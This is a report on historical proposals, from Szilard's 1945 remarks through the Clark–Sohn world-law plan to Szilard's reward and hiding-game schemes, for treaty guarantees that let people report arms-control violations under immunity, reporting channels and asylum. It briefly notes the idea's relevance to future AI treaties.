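# Treaty guarantees of asylum, protection and international channels for people who report violations

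## The problem: reporting a treaty violation can be treason

Arms-control treaties limit or ban weapons, and each government that joins one wants to know whether the others are complying. Since the end of the Second World War, some scientists and lawyers have argued that these treaties should protect people who could reveal violations. They propose a treaty guarantee, a clause that would require every member state to let people inside its borders report suspected violations to an international body, forbid the state to punish them, and offer them and their families a safe home abroad. No major arms treaty has adopted such a clause.

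In this report, the inspectorate is the international body that checks compliance. A reporter is a person who tells the inspectorate about a suspected violation in their own country (Cold War writers often used "informer"). An insider is a reporter who learned of the violation through their own work, as a weapons scientist might. The case for relying on reporters begins with the gaps in other ways of checking compliance.

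### How governments verify a treaty

Verification usually begins with each government declaring what it has, such as missiles and their bases, or nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then visit some of the sites and compare the declaration with what is there. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a guide for future negotiators, describes the wider set of measures that came out of the arms talks of the 1980s: short-notice visits to declared sites, permanent monitoring of missile factories, and "challenge" inspections at places where no treaty-limited weapon should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, also uses seals and cameras.

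Governments also watch each other from a distance, using their own satellites, radiation sensors and other intelligence tools, which diplomats call "national technical means". Some treaties have relied on these alone. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water did so because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The two American–Soviet agreements of 1972, on missile defences and missile launchers, also relied only on national technical means. Satellites are good at observing fixed launchers but not stored warheads. As Mayhew and colleagues point out, the American–Soviet treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed accounting rules.

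All these methods are better at showing that a declaration is correct than that it is complete. Until 1991 the IAEA's inspectors concentrated in practice on declared material at declared facilities, and Iraq ran a weapons programme outside their view. The agency's governing board responded in 1997 by approving a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. After dismantling its bombs, South Africa let inspectors in "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct the programme's history. But its government wanted to be believed, and a government that is cheating has good reason to offer less access.

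### Who knows about hidden work

Weapons development involves research, testing, production and deployment, but instruments detect only testing and deployment well. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, a law-journal note on citizen reporting, explains that seismic and atmospheric analysis can detect tests at great distances and that satellites make deployment very hard to hide. Laboratories and workshops are harder to detect because so many ordinary buildings could house them. But research and production both rely on people who could report a violation. Research depends on highly skilled staff at a few centres, and production employs large workforces. Their reports would also come early, while other governments still had time to respond.

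It is less certain that enough of those people would understand what they were working on. Portnoy's example is the V-2, a fairly simple German wartime rocket with more than 80,000 parts. Thousands of people have to make those parts, but someone who machines a valve need not know what it is for, and a secretive state can divide the work so that few do. The number of people involved also depends on the size of the violation. Under a treaty that froze each side at well over a thousand missiles, a violation large enough to change the military balance would involve many thousands of citizens, but under a total ban, Portnoy thought, a small group of scientists and politicians might put together three or four warheads that fit in suitcases.

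This second case worried Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and later campaigned for a world without nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) wrote that verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable for other weapons, but that the error for a nuclear ban had to be very nearly zero, because a state could blackmail the rest with even a few hidden bombs. Rotblat was more hopeful than Portnoy about detection from inside, because even keeping a concealed arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities. That seems largely right for new production. The argument is weaker for a handful of warheads held back from an existing stockpile, since the work that requires many people is already finished, and the inspectorate might have to hope that one member of a very small and carefully chosen group reports them.

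### An engineer with something to report

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at a plant that enriches uranium for power stations. Her country has signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons and has declared the plant, which inspectors visit regularly. Her director then moves her to an undeclared hall at another site, where machines enrich uranium far beyond the level power stations use. The order comes from the ministry, and she signed a secrecy agreement when she took the job.

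The treaty her government is violating is an agreement between states. Unless her country has written it into domestic law, a judge there may be unable to enforce it against the ministry. But if she describes the second hall to anyone outside, prosecutors can charge her with breach of official secrets or espionage, and in some countries with treason, which may carry the death penalty.

She could still write to the inspectorate, but it has no duty to open her letter, act on it, or hide her name from her own government, which may well have a seat on its governing body. The IAEA, for example, began to use intelligence from member states after the Iraqi discovery, but as late as 2009 it had no formal channel for individual scientists. She could therefore pass her information through a foreign intelligence service, but that would make her a spy in the ordinary sense of the word.

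She also can't count on being able to leave the country. Human rights law includes a right to leave any country, including one's own, but it lets governments restrict that right for national security, and someone who knows weapons secrets is an especially clear case for restriction. Her husband and children would need to leave too.

Something close to this happened in Germany after the First World War. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled in a memorandum of March 1945 that many Germans were willing to tell the Allied control commission about breaches of the disarmament terms, but that the authorities publicly tried those who did so under the German espionage law, and the courts gave them heavy sentences. The Treaty of Versailles had not required Germany to repeal that law.

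### What asylum law offers her

Territorial asylum is protection that a state gives to a foreigner who has reached its territory. The state is free to grant it, and other governments are supposed to respect the decision, but the engineer has no right to be granted it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to seek and enjoy asylum, but not a right to receive it.

Non-refoulement is the rule that a state may not return a person to a place where they face persecution. It binds all parties to the 1951 Refugee Convention, but the convention covers only persecution for particular reasons, such as race, religion or political opinion. The engineer's government would say that it wants her for breaking a secrecy law that applies to everybody. Her lawyers would argue that it is really punishing her for a political act, but she could not be sure in advance that they would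 win.

Both protections begin only once she has crossed the border. Diplomatic asylum protects her inside an embassy or similar premises while she is still in the country she fears. Local police may not enter an embassy without permission, which gives her some safety, but states have no general right under international law to shelter people there. Latin American states have recognised the practice among themselves by treaty, but most other states have not. An ambassador also cannot get her to the airport unless her own government lets her pass.

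Finally, resettlement means moving a protected person, usually with their family, to a country that has agreed to give them a lasting home. Countries generally don't have to agree.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A treaty guarantee can contain four things, and it helps to keep them apart, because a state might accept one and refuse another.

A treaty can permit people to report violations or require them to. Permission exempts treaty violations from an engineer's secrecy undertaking. A duty also puts her in the wrong if she keeps silent. Rotblat favoured a duty, partly because her colleagues would no longer see reporting as disloyal if the law required it. Portnoy doubted that a duty would move many people, since someone whose government orders secrecy while the law requires disclosure will most likely do nothing.

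Immunity from punishment is a separate promise from permission to report. A state can permit reporting in general and still prosecute an engineer who reports a violation for taking a document home, dismiss her, or make sure her husband loses his job. A serious immunity clause therefore has to cover indirect penalties, which are much harder to prove than a trial.

The reporting channel is the route by which a report reaches the inspectorate, which may be post, telephone, a local office or, today, an encrypted site. Someone at the receiving end must have a duty to read what arrives, and the sender's government must not be able to secretly monitor or block the channel.

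Asylum with resettlement is meant to protect a whistleblower if the promises of permission and immunity fail. It is more credible than those promises because it depends on other governments rather than the one she is accusing. But she still has to reach one of them, and a hostile state can stop her from leaving.

Even a treaty with all four parts would not meet two of Portnoy's conditions for success. People must recognise a violation when they see one, and the inspectorate must be able to tell a true report from a mistaken or malicious one.

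### From Szilard to the AI treaties

Szilard, who had worked on the American bomb project, returned to the subject less than seven weeks after Hiroshima, at a conference on atomic energy control at the University of Chicago. Szilard (1945) admitted he had misgivings about the proposals his own working group had agreed on the day before. He called inspection and League of Nations-style institutions "purely mechanical gadgets". He wanted, at a minimum, a worldwide "Bill of Rights for scientists and engineers", with guaranteed immunity for any who reported violations. Any of them could ask for a status that would remove them from their own government's jurisdiction. Every country would also have to revoke its espionage acts as far as they covered scientific and technical secrets.

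That last demand would have removed legal protection from technical secrets in general, although an exception for treaty violations might have been enough. Szilard also rejected the gradual approach. He compared the step to a brook that people have to jump, because those who try to wade across will get cold feet and turn back.

Szilard's other speech at the conference helps to explain the ambition. He argued that permanent peace required a world government, which in turn required people to shift their loyalty away from the nation. He did not expect education alone to achieve that, and thought it would take institutions that affected the lives and careers of at least the more educated part of society. A legal status for scientists above their own governments looks like one of these. He put the chance of reaching world government without a terrible war at about 10 per cent.

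Szilard's essay "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?", which later writers treat as the starting point, came out the following year in *One World or None* (1946), a short collection about the bomb by scientists and others, edited by Masters and Way. Time's review of the book, *World War III Preview*, reported Szilard's belief that international inspection could prevent the production of atomic bombs, which sounds more confident than his Chicago remarks. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, credits the essay with laying out the idea that civil society should help monitor and verify nuclear treaties. Szilard had already set out in Chicago the terms on which scientists could do so safely.

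A burst of plans followed from the later 1950s until about 1961. Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, named the idea "inspection by the people" in 1958. He reasoned that a major evasion needs many people and that a leak from any one of them could spoil it. Lewis Bohn, working independently, wrote of "non-physical" inspection, which aims to detect what people know. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included a reporting clause in their plan for world law, and Szilard returned to the subject in 1961, proposing large cash rewards. Bansak (2012), in a short history of the idea, links this activity to debates of the time over a nuclear test ban and over general and complete disarmament, the abolition of all national armed forces beyond those needed for policing. General and complete disarmament reached the United Nations agenda in 1959.

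By the mid-1960s interest in the idea had largely gone. Portnoy found that politicians and academics had ignored it almost completely, and that a 1968 book meant to cover every verification procedure in the disarmament talks since the war had no hint of it. Rotblat blamed the worsening Cold War and the declining stature of the United Nations. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* puts American fear of spying first and the secret development of surveillance aircraft and satellites second. Bansak also mentions satellites. Satellites did little to expose hidden laboratories and workshops, so this explanation is only partly convincing if it means that a better tool replaced a worse one. It makes more sense given the change in what governments were negotiating, because once they had given up on abolishing weapons and turned to counting launchers, they had less need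 of people inside the factories.

Discussion of abolishing nuclear weapons resumed after the Cold War, and in 1992 Rotblat revived the idea of citizens reporting violations, under the name "societal verification". Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was fresh evidence that inspectors could miss a great deal. Supporters later proposed a reporting clause for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

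The most recent interest comes from people thinking about international agreements on artificial intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) uses the nuclear record as a case study for AI treaties. It cautions that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI, because they have tended to give AI security fairly low priority. It adds that this may change as the risks become more pressing. Under an AI treaty, the insiders would include employees of AI companies.

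## The world-law plan: a binding duty, immunity and asylum

People who wanted a full treaty guarantee believed that inspectors would fail without one. Seymour Melman came to this view while directing a Columbia University study of what inspectors could catch. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) took as a test case a secret force of 200 to 400 large missiles, which he thought enough to devastate any one of the world's larger land areas. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make and an hour of labour about $5, so each missile needed some 400,000 hours of work, or a year's work from 200 people. The whole force would need between 40,000 and 80,000 person-years.

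Even so, a government could hide much of the work from inspectors who checked only materials, machines and products. Engineers could often build electronic guidance systems, for example, from components that any good supplier stocked. Missiles made before the inspectors arrived posed a harder problem. Two of Melman's contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tried to estimate the past output of a factory in the American Midwest from the relation between its inputs and products. They found that the error in such an estimate could well be too large for checking a declared stockpile.

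Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the same problem in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He passed on estimates, from apparently reliable sources, that the Soviet Union could hold back enough nuclear material from its stockpile for between about 50 and about 500 large thermonuclear bombs, with little chance of later detection. Feld thought evidence from people might be most useful once a government began to assemble hidden material into weapons and keep them ready.

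Melman thought inspectors had an advantage because a government had to hide every part of a secret programme, while inspectors needed to find only a few, and people who had worked on it could point them out. To encourage those people to come forward, the full guarantee combines a duty to report, a ban on punishment and refuge abroad.

The plan also has a moral argument behind it. Melman wanted the inspectorate to teach people everywhere that the agreement was mankind's shield against mutual extermination, and that breaking it was "a crime against humanity". On this view, the engineer from the enrichment plant is not a traitor, because the ministry has broken a rule that protects her own country as much as any other. Her government has already promised not to build the weapons, so it seems to have no legitimate interest in hiding that it is building them. Letting her report it could still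 expose legitimate secrets, because someone who can describe the hidden hall can usually describe the lawful plant next door as well, and her government may have honest reasons for keeping those details secret.

### A United Nations that could try individuals

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included the guarantee in a draft constitution for the world. Clark was a lawyer and a long-time member of Harvard's governing board, and Sohn taught international law there. Their book, *World Peace Through World Law* (1958, with new editions in 1960 and 1966), proposes detailed amendments to the United Nations Charter, based on Clark's premise that there is no peace without law.

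Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes the result as a minimal world government. It would have power only to prevent war, although an easier amendment procedure would let its powers grow. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, which would make binding laws on disarmament. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council. After two years of preparation, states would disarm in steps over ten years, until only a World Peace Force had military weapons. A United Nations Inspection Service would check compliance by both individuals and nations.

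This plan differs from most schemes for peace through courts in its attention to individuals. Ranney (2012), in *World Peace Through Law*, traces that tradition to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose plan of 1789 combined troop reductions with a common court to settle differences between nations. Clark and Sohn wanted world courts that could try people, including heads of government. They reasoned that punishing a state means sanctions or war, which harm everyone who lives there, whereas police can arrest a minister.

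Sohn was already worried about hidden weapons in 1955, when the Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* reported on a talk he gave. He said that inspectors could control future production, but asked for a UN police force with enough atomic weapons to offset any bombs the big powers had concealed. The book's reporting clauses address the same danger by giving people who know about concealed bombs a reason to come forward.

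### The duty to report

The plan's disarmament annex has two sections on reporting, which Rotblat reproduces from the 1960 edition. They first require "any person" who has "any information" about a violation to report all of it immediately to the Inspection Service.

Clark and Sohn's duty to report is very broad. It binds foreigners as well as citizens, from factory workers to government ministers. It sets no minimum for how serious the violation must be or how sure the person must feel, and it covers breaches of any law or regulation that the UN makes under the annex. A clerk who noticed a false entry in a parts inventory would have the same duty as an engineer who had seen a hidden enrichment hall. People would not have to judge whether a violation was serious enough to report, but the Inspection Service would receive far too many minor complaints.

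Read literally, the duty to report also covers failures to report. The duty is part of the annex, so a person who keeps silent violates the annex, and a colleague who knows about the silence must report that too. Clark and Sohn may not have intended this, but it would make it risky for the engineer to ask a friend at work what she should do. The duty also requires her to report "immediately", so if she takes six months to find the courage, she admits a violation of her own by reporting. Neither section sets a penalty for silence or provides an amnesty for people who report late.

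### Rewards and asylum

In the annex, Clark and Sohn instructed the General Assembly to make regulations on asylum for people who supply information and for their families, but did not grant asylum directly. The same regulations would cover rewards, an idea that Szilard later took much further. The wording is mandatory, so the Assembly would have to act, but it could decide almost everything about how asylum worked.

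The Assembly would have to decide who admits the family, since the UN has no territory where it could settle them. It could give each member state a quota, pay states that volunteered, or leave each case to a national immigration service, which might refuse. It would also have to define "family", because the engineer's government could still threaten relatives who stayed behind, such as her parents.

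Clark and Sohn left open the harder choice of when a report qualifies for asylum. The provision covers people who supply information about a violation, and an engineer who has made an honest mistake has arguably not done that. If the Assembly made her wait until inspectors had confirmed her report, she would still be in her country during the investigation, when her government had most reason to find out who had talked. If it offered asylum as soon as a report arrived, people who only wanted to emigrate would have a motive to invent violations. If the Inspection Service decided, it would probably be generous, because it wants more reports. A court would be more careful but slower.

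The two sections also contain no provision for getting anyone out of the country. They do not oblige the accused government to issue a passport or to let the family reach an airport. The ban on punishment may help a little, since refusing someone an exit visa because she reported a violation is a kind of penalty. But her government would answer that it refuses exit visas to everyone with her security clearance.

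### The ban on punishment

The other section forbids every nation to penalise, "directly, or indirectly", any person or organisation that gives the UN information about a violation of the annex. Clark and Sohn drafted this part well. The word "indirectly" extends the ban to penalties short of a trial. Because the ban also protects organisations, a laboratory or a trade union could report in its own name without any single employee having to sign. The ban binds all nations, so the accused government could not ask an ally to punish the informant instead.

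It has three gaps, though. First, the ban binds nations, not employers, so it would not cover the engineer's dismissal by a private company unless she could show that her government was behind it.

Another problem is in the wording. The duty to report covers violations of the annex and of any law or regulation made under it, but the ban on punishment mentions only violations of the annex. Someone who reported a breach of a regulation, as the duty requires, would have to argue that it also violated the annex in order to be protected. She would probably win, but people shouldn't have to rely on that argument when deciding whether to risk their careers.

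The most serious gap is that the engineer is not protected from prosecution for what she did before she reported. She ran the machines in the hidden hall, so if her government prosecutes her for illegal enrichment, it can claim to be enforcing the treaty and not punishing her for the report. Many of the best-informed insiders will be in this position, because they learned of the violation by taking part in it. The world courts could also try her, since the ban applies to nations and not to the UN. The plan's bill of rights would not help her much, since it limits what the UN may do to people but not what their own governments may do. Competition authorities address the same problem by offering leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and a reporting clause needs something similar.

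The 1966 edition added a second route to disarmament. States that did not want to amend the Charter could sign a separate treaty creating a World Disarmament and World Development Organization alongside the existing UN. The treaty version would complete disarmament in six years instead of twelve. A review of that edition in an American law journal, also titled *World Peace Through World Law* (1968), found the two versions' provisions generally equivalent, so the reporting clauses presumably carried over.

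### Bohn: making concealment a crime at home

Lewis Bohn wanted a binding duty that national courts could apply. He had described his method of inspecting people's knowledge, which he called "psychological inspection", in an unpublished memorandum of January 1956, before Melman's study or Clark and Sohn's book. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a paper from the American research institute RAND, calls the method promising because it applies to a wide range of activities that a treaty might limit and can supplement physical inspection.

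In a 1961 essay quoted by Rotblat, Bohn proposed that the arms-control agreement require every participating government to pass a law making it a crime to violate the agreement or to keep information about a violation secret from the international control agency. Each government would also have to publicise the law to its own people, and the other parties would treat failure to do so as a major violation of the treaty.

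The publicity rule is the cleverer of the two. Inspectors can check whether a government has passed and advertised a law without relying on a secret source, so the other parties could test its good faith long before anyone had a hidden factory to report. They could treat a refusal as a warning sign. Compliance could also make it harder for a government to recruit people to hide weapons, because they would already have been told that helping was a crime.

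Bohn's law would also remove part of the legal contradiction the engineer faces, because she could point to a statute of her own country, in her own language, that required her to speak. But the secrecy law would remain in force, and a judge would have to decide which statute prevailed. Bohn's formula leaves that question open. Szilard demanded in 1945 that countries revoke their espionage acts for technical secrets, which would have resolved it. A new law could also resolve it with one sentence giving it priority over every duty of secrecy.

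The proposal is weakest where the government itself is the violator, because it will not prosecute its scientists for keeping an illegal programme secret. Only a later government or a foreign court might prosecute them, and both may seem remote. Portnoy added that people would be particularly inclined to do nothing if circumstances had changed and the violation now looked justified, for example because a rival seemed to be rearming. A criminal duty to report is more useful against violations the government has not ordered, such as those by a general or a company acting alone, because prosecutors then have good reason to enforce it.

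### Melman: protection that starts at once

Melman also wanted the treaty to make reporting an explicit duty of citizens. He added that people who reported secret production must be automatically guaranteed the inspectorate's protection. This could include "temporary local security" where they lived and help moving to another country.

The word "automatically" deals with the question Clark and Sohn left to the Assembly, because nobody would have to rule on whether a report was good enough before the reporter received help. Local security would protect her during the weeks when inspectors checked her account, and she could move abroad later if necessary. This also limits the harm from false claims, because a person who invented a violation to emigrate would get a few weeks of protection and not necessarily a new country.

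Melman did not explain who would do the guarding. His estimates of the field staff needed to inspect reactors, mines, aircraft plants and other sites in the United States add up to between about 15,000 and 31,000 people, but they cover only technical staff, and he made no separate estimate for protection. A safe house would also need a legal status like an embassy's, or the local police could enter it. Melman did insist that the inspectorate have unrestricted access to people as well as places. This would not prevent an arrest, but inspectors could ask to see someone who had disappeared after reporting a violation, and a refusal would be informative.

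Melman thought violations might have to go before courts outside any national system, and he asked the legal profession to work out how. He also left open whether officials should be held personally responsible for violations or only the state should. Clark and Sohn had drafted answers to both questions, so their courts fit fairly well with Melman's protection scheme.

Melman acknowledged that the scheme might fail in the Soviet Union and its allies, where he doubted that people could criticise their government without fear of serious reprisal. An opinion poll in six countries had encouraged him, but none of them was communist. If the fear persisted, he wrote, inspection in the communist countries would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate's own monitoring. This is a serious concession, because inspectors most need people inside a closed society to supplement instruments and site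 visits. He hoped that the presence of international inspectors, repeatedly inviting people to cooperate, might change the atmosphere.

### What survives without a world government

Clark and Sohn's clauses depend on different parts of their plan. Treaties ordinarily bind states, so a duty on "any person" requires a UN that can make law for individuals, and courts to apply it. The asylum regulations require an Assembly that can legislate. Today's General Assembly can only recommend such rules, and a government that did not want to admit the engineer's family could ignore the recommendation. The ban on punishment requires somebody who can enforce it against a government already breaking the treaty.

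The full plan would give the engineer one protection that an ordinary treaty could not easily match: the minister who ordered her arrest could stand trial before a world court. Officials who are willing to let their country suffer sanctions might hesitate if they faced prison. The World Peace Force would be less useful to her. It could defeat an army, but the plan leaves states with police for internal order, and a couple of officers could still arrest her.

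Under the plan's timetable, reporters would also be best protected in the final years, when the inspectorate should need them least. A government that means to cheat will hide weapons before the first inspection or early in disarmament. The people who moved those weapons are the most valuable witnesses then, while their memories are fresh. But national armies are still strong at that point, and the UN force and courts are new.

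Sohn's essay in Daedalus sets out how enforcement could work under a limited treaty. It assumes one or more arms-control agreements, but no complete system of world law. An International Disarmament Organization would carry out inspections, and special courts would hear disputes. One version would have eight regional courts, each with three judges from outside the region, and an appeal court of three Western, three communist and three neutral judges. Sohn wanted international courts because neither side in the Cold War trusted the other's judges.

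Individuals remain part of this scheme, though less directly. Sohn thought it important not to assume that a government was behind every violation. If a person or company broke the treaty, the organisation would first ask the state concerned to stop the activity and punish those responsible. It would step in only if the state did too little or nothing. It could also appeal to the international tribunal if a national court acquitted someone by misreading the treaty, or imposed too light a sentence. The tribunal's judgments would have the same force as local ones, and it could collect fines from property the offender owned abroad.

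This arrangement is awkward for the engineer because it gives the state she is accusing the first chance to punish. That state could prosecute a few technicians, perhaps including her, and declare the matter closed. An appeal against a lenient sentence would not help with that.

She also could not take her government to court. Sohn would have let private persons challenge the organisation's decisions against them and claim compensation if its officials injured them. She could therefore seek compensation if an inspector leaked her name, but not if the ministry then imprisoned her. The organisation would have to act for her. It could complain to Sohn's courts that a state had failed to perform its obligations, and her arrest would be such a failure if the treaty banned punishing people who report violations. Her safety would then depend on whether the organisation thought her case worth a dispute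 with a member state.

If it won and the state ignored the judgment, the remaining sanctions are too large for the purpose. Sohn proposed economic measures first, such as stopping aid, cutting trade and freezing foreign assets. He admitted that these had shown little effect against a superpower or a country it supported. After that, the other states could cancel the treaty or threaten to. Probably no government would give up limits on hydrogen bombs because Moscow or Washington had jailed one engineer. Sohn also wanted sanctions in proportion to the violation, which would rule out cancellation in such a case.

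Sohn's essay contains a more suitable response, although he did not propose it for this purpose. If a treaty fixed the number of inspections, he would have let the tribunal authorise more when there was reasonable cause to suspect a prohibited activity. A treaty could treat the punishment of someone who reported a violation as reasonable cause. A government that arrested the engineer would then bring inspectors to the place it was trying to hide. This would not free her, but it would remove much of the benefit of silencing her, and it needs no world police. It would do less against a government that punished her quietly or on an unrelated charge.

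Without the full plan, Bohn's national laws could still impose the duty, and an ordinary treaty could still ban punishment, though with weaker enforcement. Asylum would be weakened least, provided that other states promise in advance to admit reporters and their families, because states can open their own borders without a world legislature. These measures would not help a reporter leave her own country.

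Governments briefly moved towards the larger structure that Clark and Sohn had in mind. In September 1961 the American and Soviet negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed on a joint statement of principles for later negotiations on general and complete disarmament. Baratta calls it a complete plan, but it was only a basis for those negotiations. It included a UN peace force and an international disarmament organisation whose inspections no state could veto, but no duty to report violations and no protection for people who reported them.

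## The lighter alternative: channels and rewards run by consent

A government may want its own people to report violations, because that is one of the few ways it can show its rivals that it isn't hiding anything. The treaty need not contain much if the government wants these reports. Citizens will notice if it doesn't, and then no clause is likely to make them come forward. Leo Szilard took this view in 1961 and proposed to rely on the government's cooperation, although in 1945 he had asked for a status that would take scientists out of their own government's jurisdiction.

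Szilard (1961) thought that the problem of inspection looked insoluble only because people kept trying to design a foolproof treaty. He made this argument in *On Disarmament*, a paper for one of the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed weapons. Such a treaty, he thought, would take many years to draft and still could not cover every evasion already foreseen, and new ones would appear later. He also doubted that foreign inspectors, in almost any number, could find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide.

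He started instead from the fact that the United States, the Soviet Union and China could each leave a disarmament treaty whenever they liked. If all three benefited from the treaty, each would have to convince the other two that it was not cheating, because an unconvinced power might withdraw. The treaty therefore had only to recognise that each could halt or reverse disarmament if the others failed to reassure it, and did not need to prescribe any inspection for them. The three would discuss beforehand what might count as reassurance, and each could then choose its own method.

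A government can say it has done its duty under an ordinary inspection clause once it admits the agreed number of inspectors. Szilard's arrangement helps the government only if its rivals feel reassured, so a law that protects reporters on paper but frightens them in practice would not help it much.

### The President's offer

Szilard expected governments to keep some military secrets during a first period of disarmament and to accept all-out inspection after that. The United States would then have to show that it had not kept more bombs than the treaty allowed.

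The President would explain on television, on radio and in the newspapers why the government had signed the treaty and wanted to keep it. He would admit that violations might occur, but would blame them on over-zealous subordinate agencies that did not understand America's true interests. He would therefore tell Americans, above all scientists and engineers, that they had a patriotic duty to look for violations and report them to an International Control Commission. Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive $1 million from the President's Contingency Fund, free of income tax. A recipient who wanted to live abroad with his family could take the money with him without currency restrictions.

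The remark about over-zealous agencies lets an engineer report a hidden enrichment hall without accusing the President, and lets the President accept her report without admitting wrongdoing. If he did order the violation, he has told the officials who run it that he will disown them. Portnoy expected publicity campaigns of this kind to damage morale inside a cheating government and leave its staff unsure of the real policy.

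Other governments can also hear the speech for themselves. The Canadian defence ministry's *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982) says that purely national reporting systems give the other parties little confidence, but that outsiders can at least monitor what high officials say in public. It summarises a plan by the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who wanted leaders to repeat the appeal every year on solemn occasions, such as 4 July in the United States and 1 May in the Soviet Union.

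Szilard saw two faults in the broadcast. If there were no hidden bombs, people would soon tire of looking for them. The speech might also fail in the Soviet Union, where people would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against the government's orders. He had discussed the general idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and thought the Soviet government would consider it seriously, but he had not decided whether it could create conditions in which its citizens would report.

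### Should reporters be paid?

In 1961, a million dollars would buy a hundred years of full-time work at the $5 an hour that Melman used to estimate the labour in a missile. Crawford and colleagues report that in the same year Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed an untaxed award of $100,000 or more for reports that the inspectorate could verify, and a treaty right for people who reported violations and their families to take sanctuary abroad whenever they wanted.

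One reason to pay people who report violations is the likely damage to their careers. An engineer who reports her ministry will probably never work in her field again, and may have to start over in a country where her qualifications count for little. Payment also makes the government's appeal for reports more believable, because it costs the government something.

Rotblat would have refunded a reporter's expenses but thought anything more was debatable. He wrote that reporting should come from a deeply felt moral obligation and that money might encourage false reports. Paying only for confirmed violations partly addresses the second concern, because someone who invents a violation gets nothing when inspectors find no evidence. But a very large prize makes wild guesses worthwhile. With a $1 million prize, a guess with one chance in a thousand of being right is worth $1,000 on average and costs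 only a stamp to send. Wiesner's figure of $100,000 would reduce that average to $100. A reward also makes it easy for the accused government to say that the person who reported it betrayed the country for money.

Portnoy objected that it was hard to imagine how anyone would deliver the reward if the reporter's government opposed it. Paying it from the Contingency Fund, as Szilard proposed, makes this problem worse, because the President controls the fund and may have the most to lose from the report.

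### The version with dolphins

Szilard described a sturdier arrangement in "The Voice of the Dolphins" (e-book edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), a satirical story from about the same time. In it, dolphins call an informal disarmament conference in Vienna in 1987, where the Russian scientists propose a reporting scheme for their own country.

The Control Commission has offices in every Russian city, where an informant can go with his whole family to make a statement. If the Commission decides that the statement reveals a violation, the Russian government must immediately deposit the $1 million award with the Commission. The government gets the money back only if it proves that the information was wrong.

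Informants can then leave Russia with their families. Portnoy described the offices as granting asylum, which goes a little further than Szilard's story. In the story, the Russian government promises to let people out, but no other country is obliged to take them in.

The Russians in the story expect most informants to stay. Those who do must report to the Commission every six months to show that nobody has arrested or shot them, and they collect an instalment of the award each time. Arresting or shooting an informant also violates the treaty, and whoever reports it earns another $1 million.

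Paying the reward in instalments is a good way to detect trouble, because the engineer has a strong reason to collect each payment and the Commission can suspect something is wrong if she misses an appointment. But six months is a long time between payments, and a government could also let her keep her appointments while threatening her parents to control what she says there.

The story also deals with the military secrets that countries may still need to keep, a problem that Szilard's Pugwash paper mostly assumes away. If countries have disarmed almost completely, they have no military secrets left and can let people tell the Commission anything. But a country that keeps some rockets and moves them around on trucks and trains has to keep their positions secret. Under the conference organisers' memorandum, "Inspecting the Informant", people may report everything except the positions of lawful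 rockets, and governments may "inspect" informants while they are passing on their information.

That would probably ruin the scheme, because the engineer would be describing the hidden hall in front of an official of the government she is accusing. Governments can easily consent to open reporting when they have few secrets left, but most treaties they might sign would leave them with many.

Szilard's Americans think the scheme would detect violations, but they are not sure that their own country would abandon the treaty even after a rather serious one. This is a problem for his whole approach, because the right to withdraw gives each government a reason to reassure the others. The conference responds by defining ten levels of armament in the treaty in advance. A great power that had lost confidence could then move everyone back up to a higher level without ending the agreement.

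### The hiding game

To keep people looking, Szilard proposed to give them something to find. His game would work like this:

1. The American government appoints committees of three to seven people and tells each committee to hide a bomb or rocket. The members may lie, cheat and threaten to keep the place secret. For every year that the weapon stays hidden, they receive a bonus equal to their salary.
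2. Each committee writes an account of how and where it hid the weapon. The government seals the account in a numbered envelope and deposits it with the Control Commission. It also deposits numbered envelopes that contain only a blank sheet, so nobody can work out how many weapons there are by counting envelopes.
3. The President asks the public to join in, and offers a substantial reward to anyone who tells the Commission where a weapon is.
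4. When a report arrives, the government gives the Commission the number of the envelope that describes that weapon. If no envelope describes it, the weapon was never part of the game and the government has some explaining to do.
5. From time to time, other nations pick perhaps fifty envelopes at random and open them. The share that contain an account gives them an idea of how many weapons the committees have hidden, and so of how good the public is at finding them.

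Other nations could use this to estimate the chance that a hidden weapon is discovered. Suppose the government has deposited 100 envelopes, and at the end of the year other nations open 50 of them and find 20 accounts. They would estimate that the committees had hidden 40 weapons. If citizens reported 30 of the 40 during the year, a hidden weapon had about a 75 per cent chance of discovery.

Suppose the government has also hidden three weapons outside the game. If these are just as easy to find, and the discovery of each is independent of the others, the chance that citizens find at least one within the year is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. Forty weapons is a small sample, but even if the true rate of discovery were only 60 per cent, the chance of finding at least one would still be about 94 per cent.

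The game would also make reporting less frightening. Someone who finds a hidden bomb would not have to decide whether her government is cheating, because she could report the bomb as a player. If the police questioned her, she could say she thought it was part of the game. Szilard's committees may tell gullible citizens that America has to hide bombs because other governments are doing so. A government that was really cheating would probably tell the same story, and the public would already have some practice in rejecting it.

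### Are real violations as easy to find?

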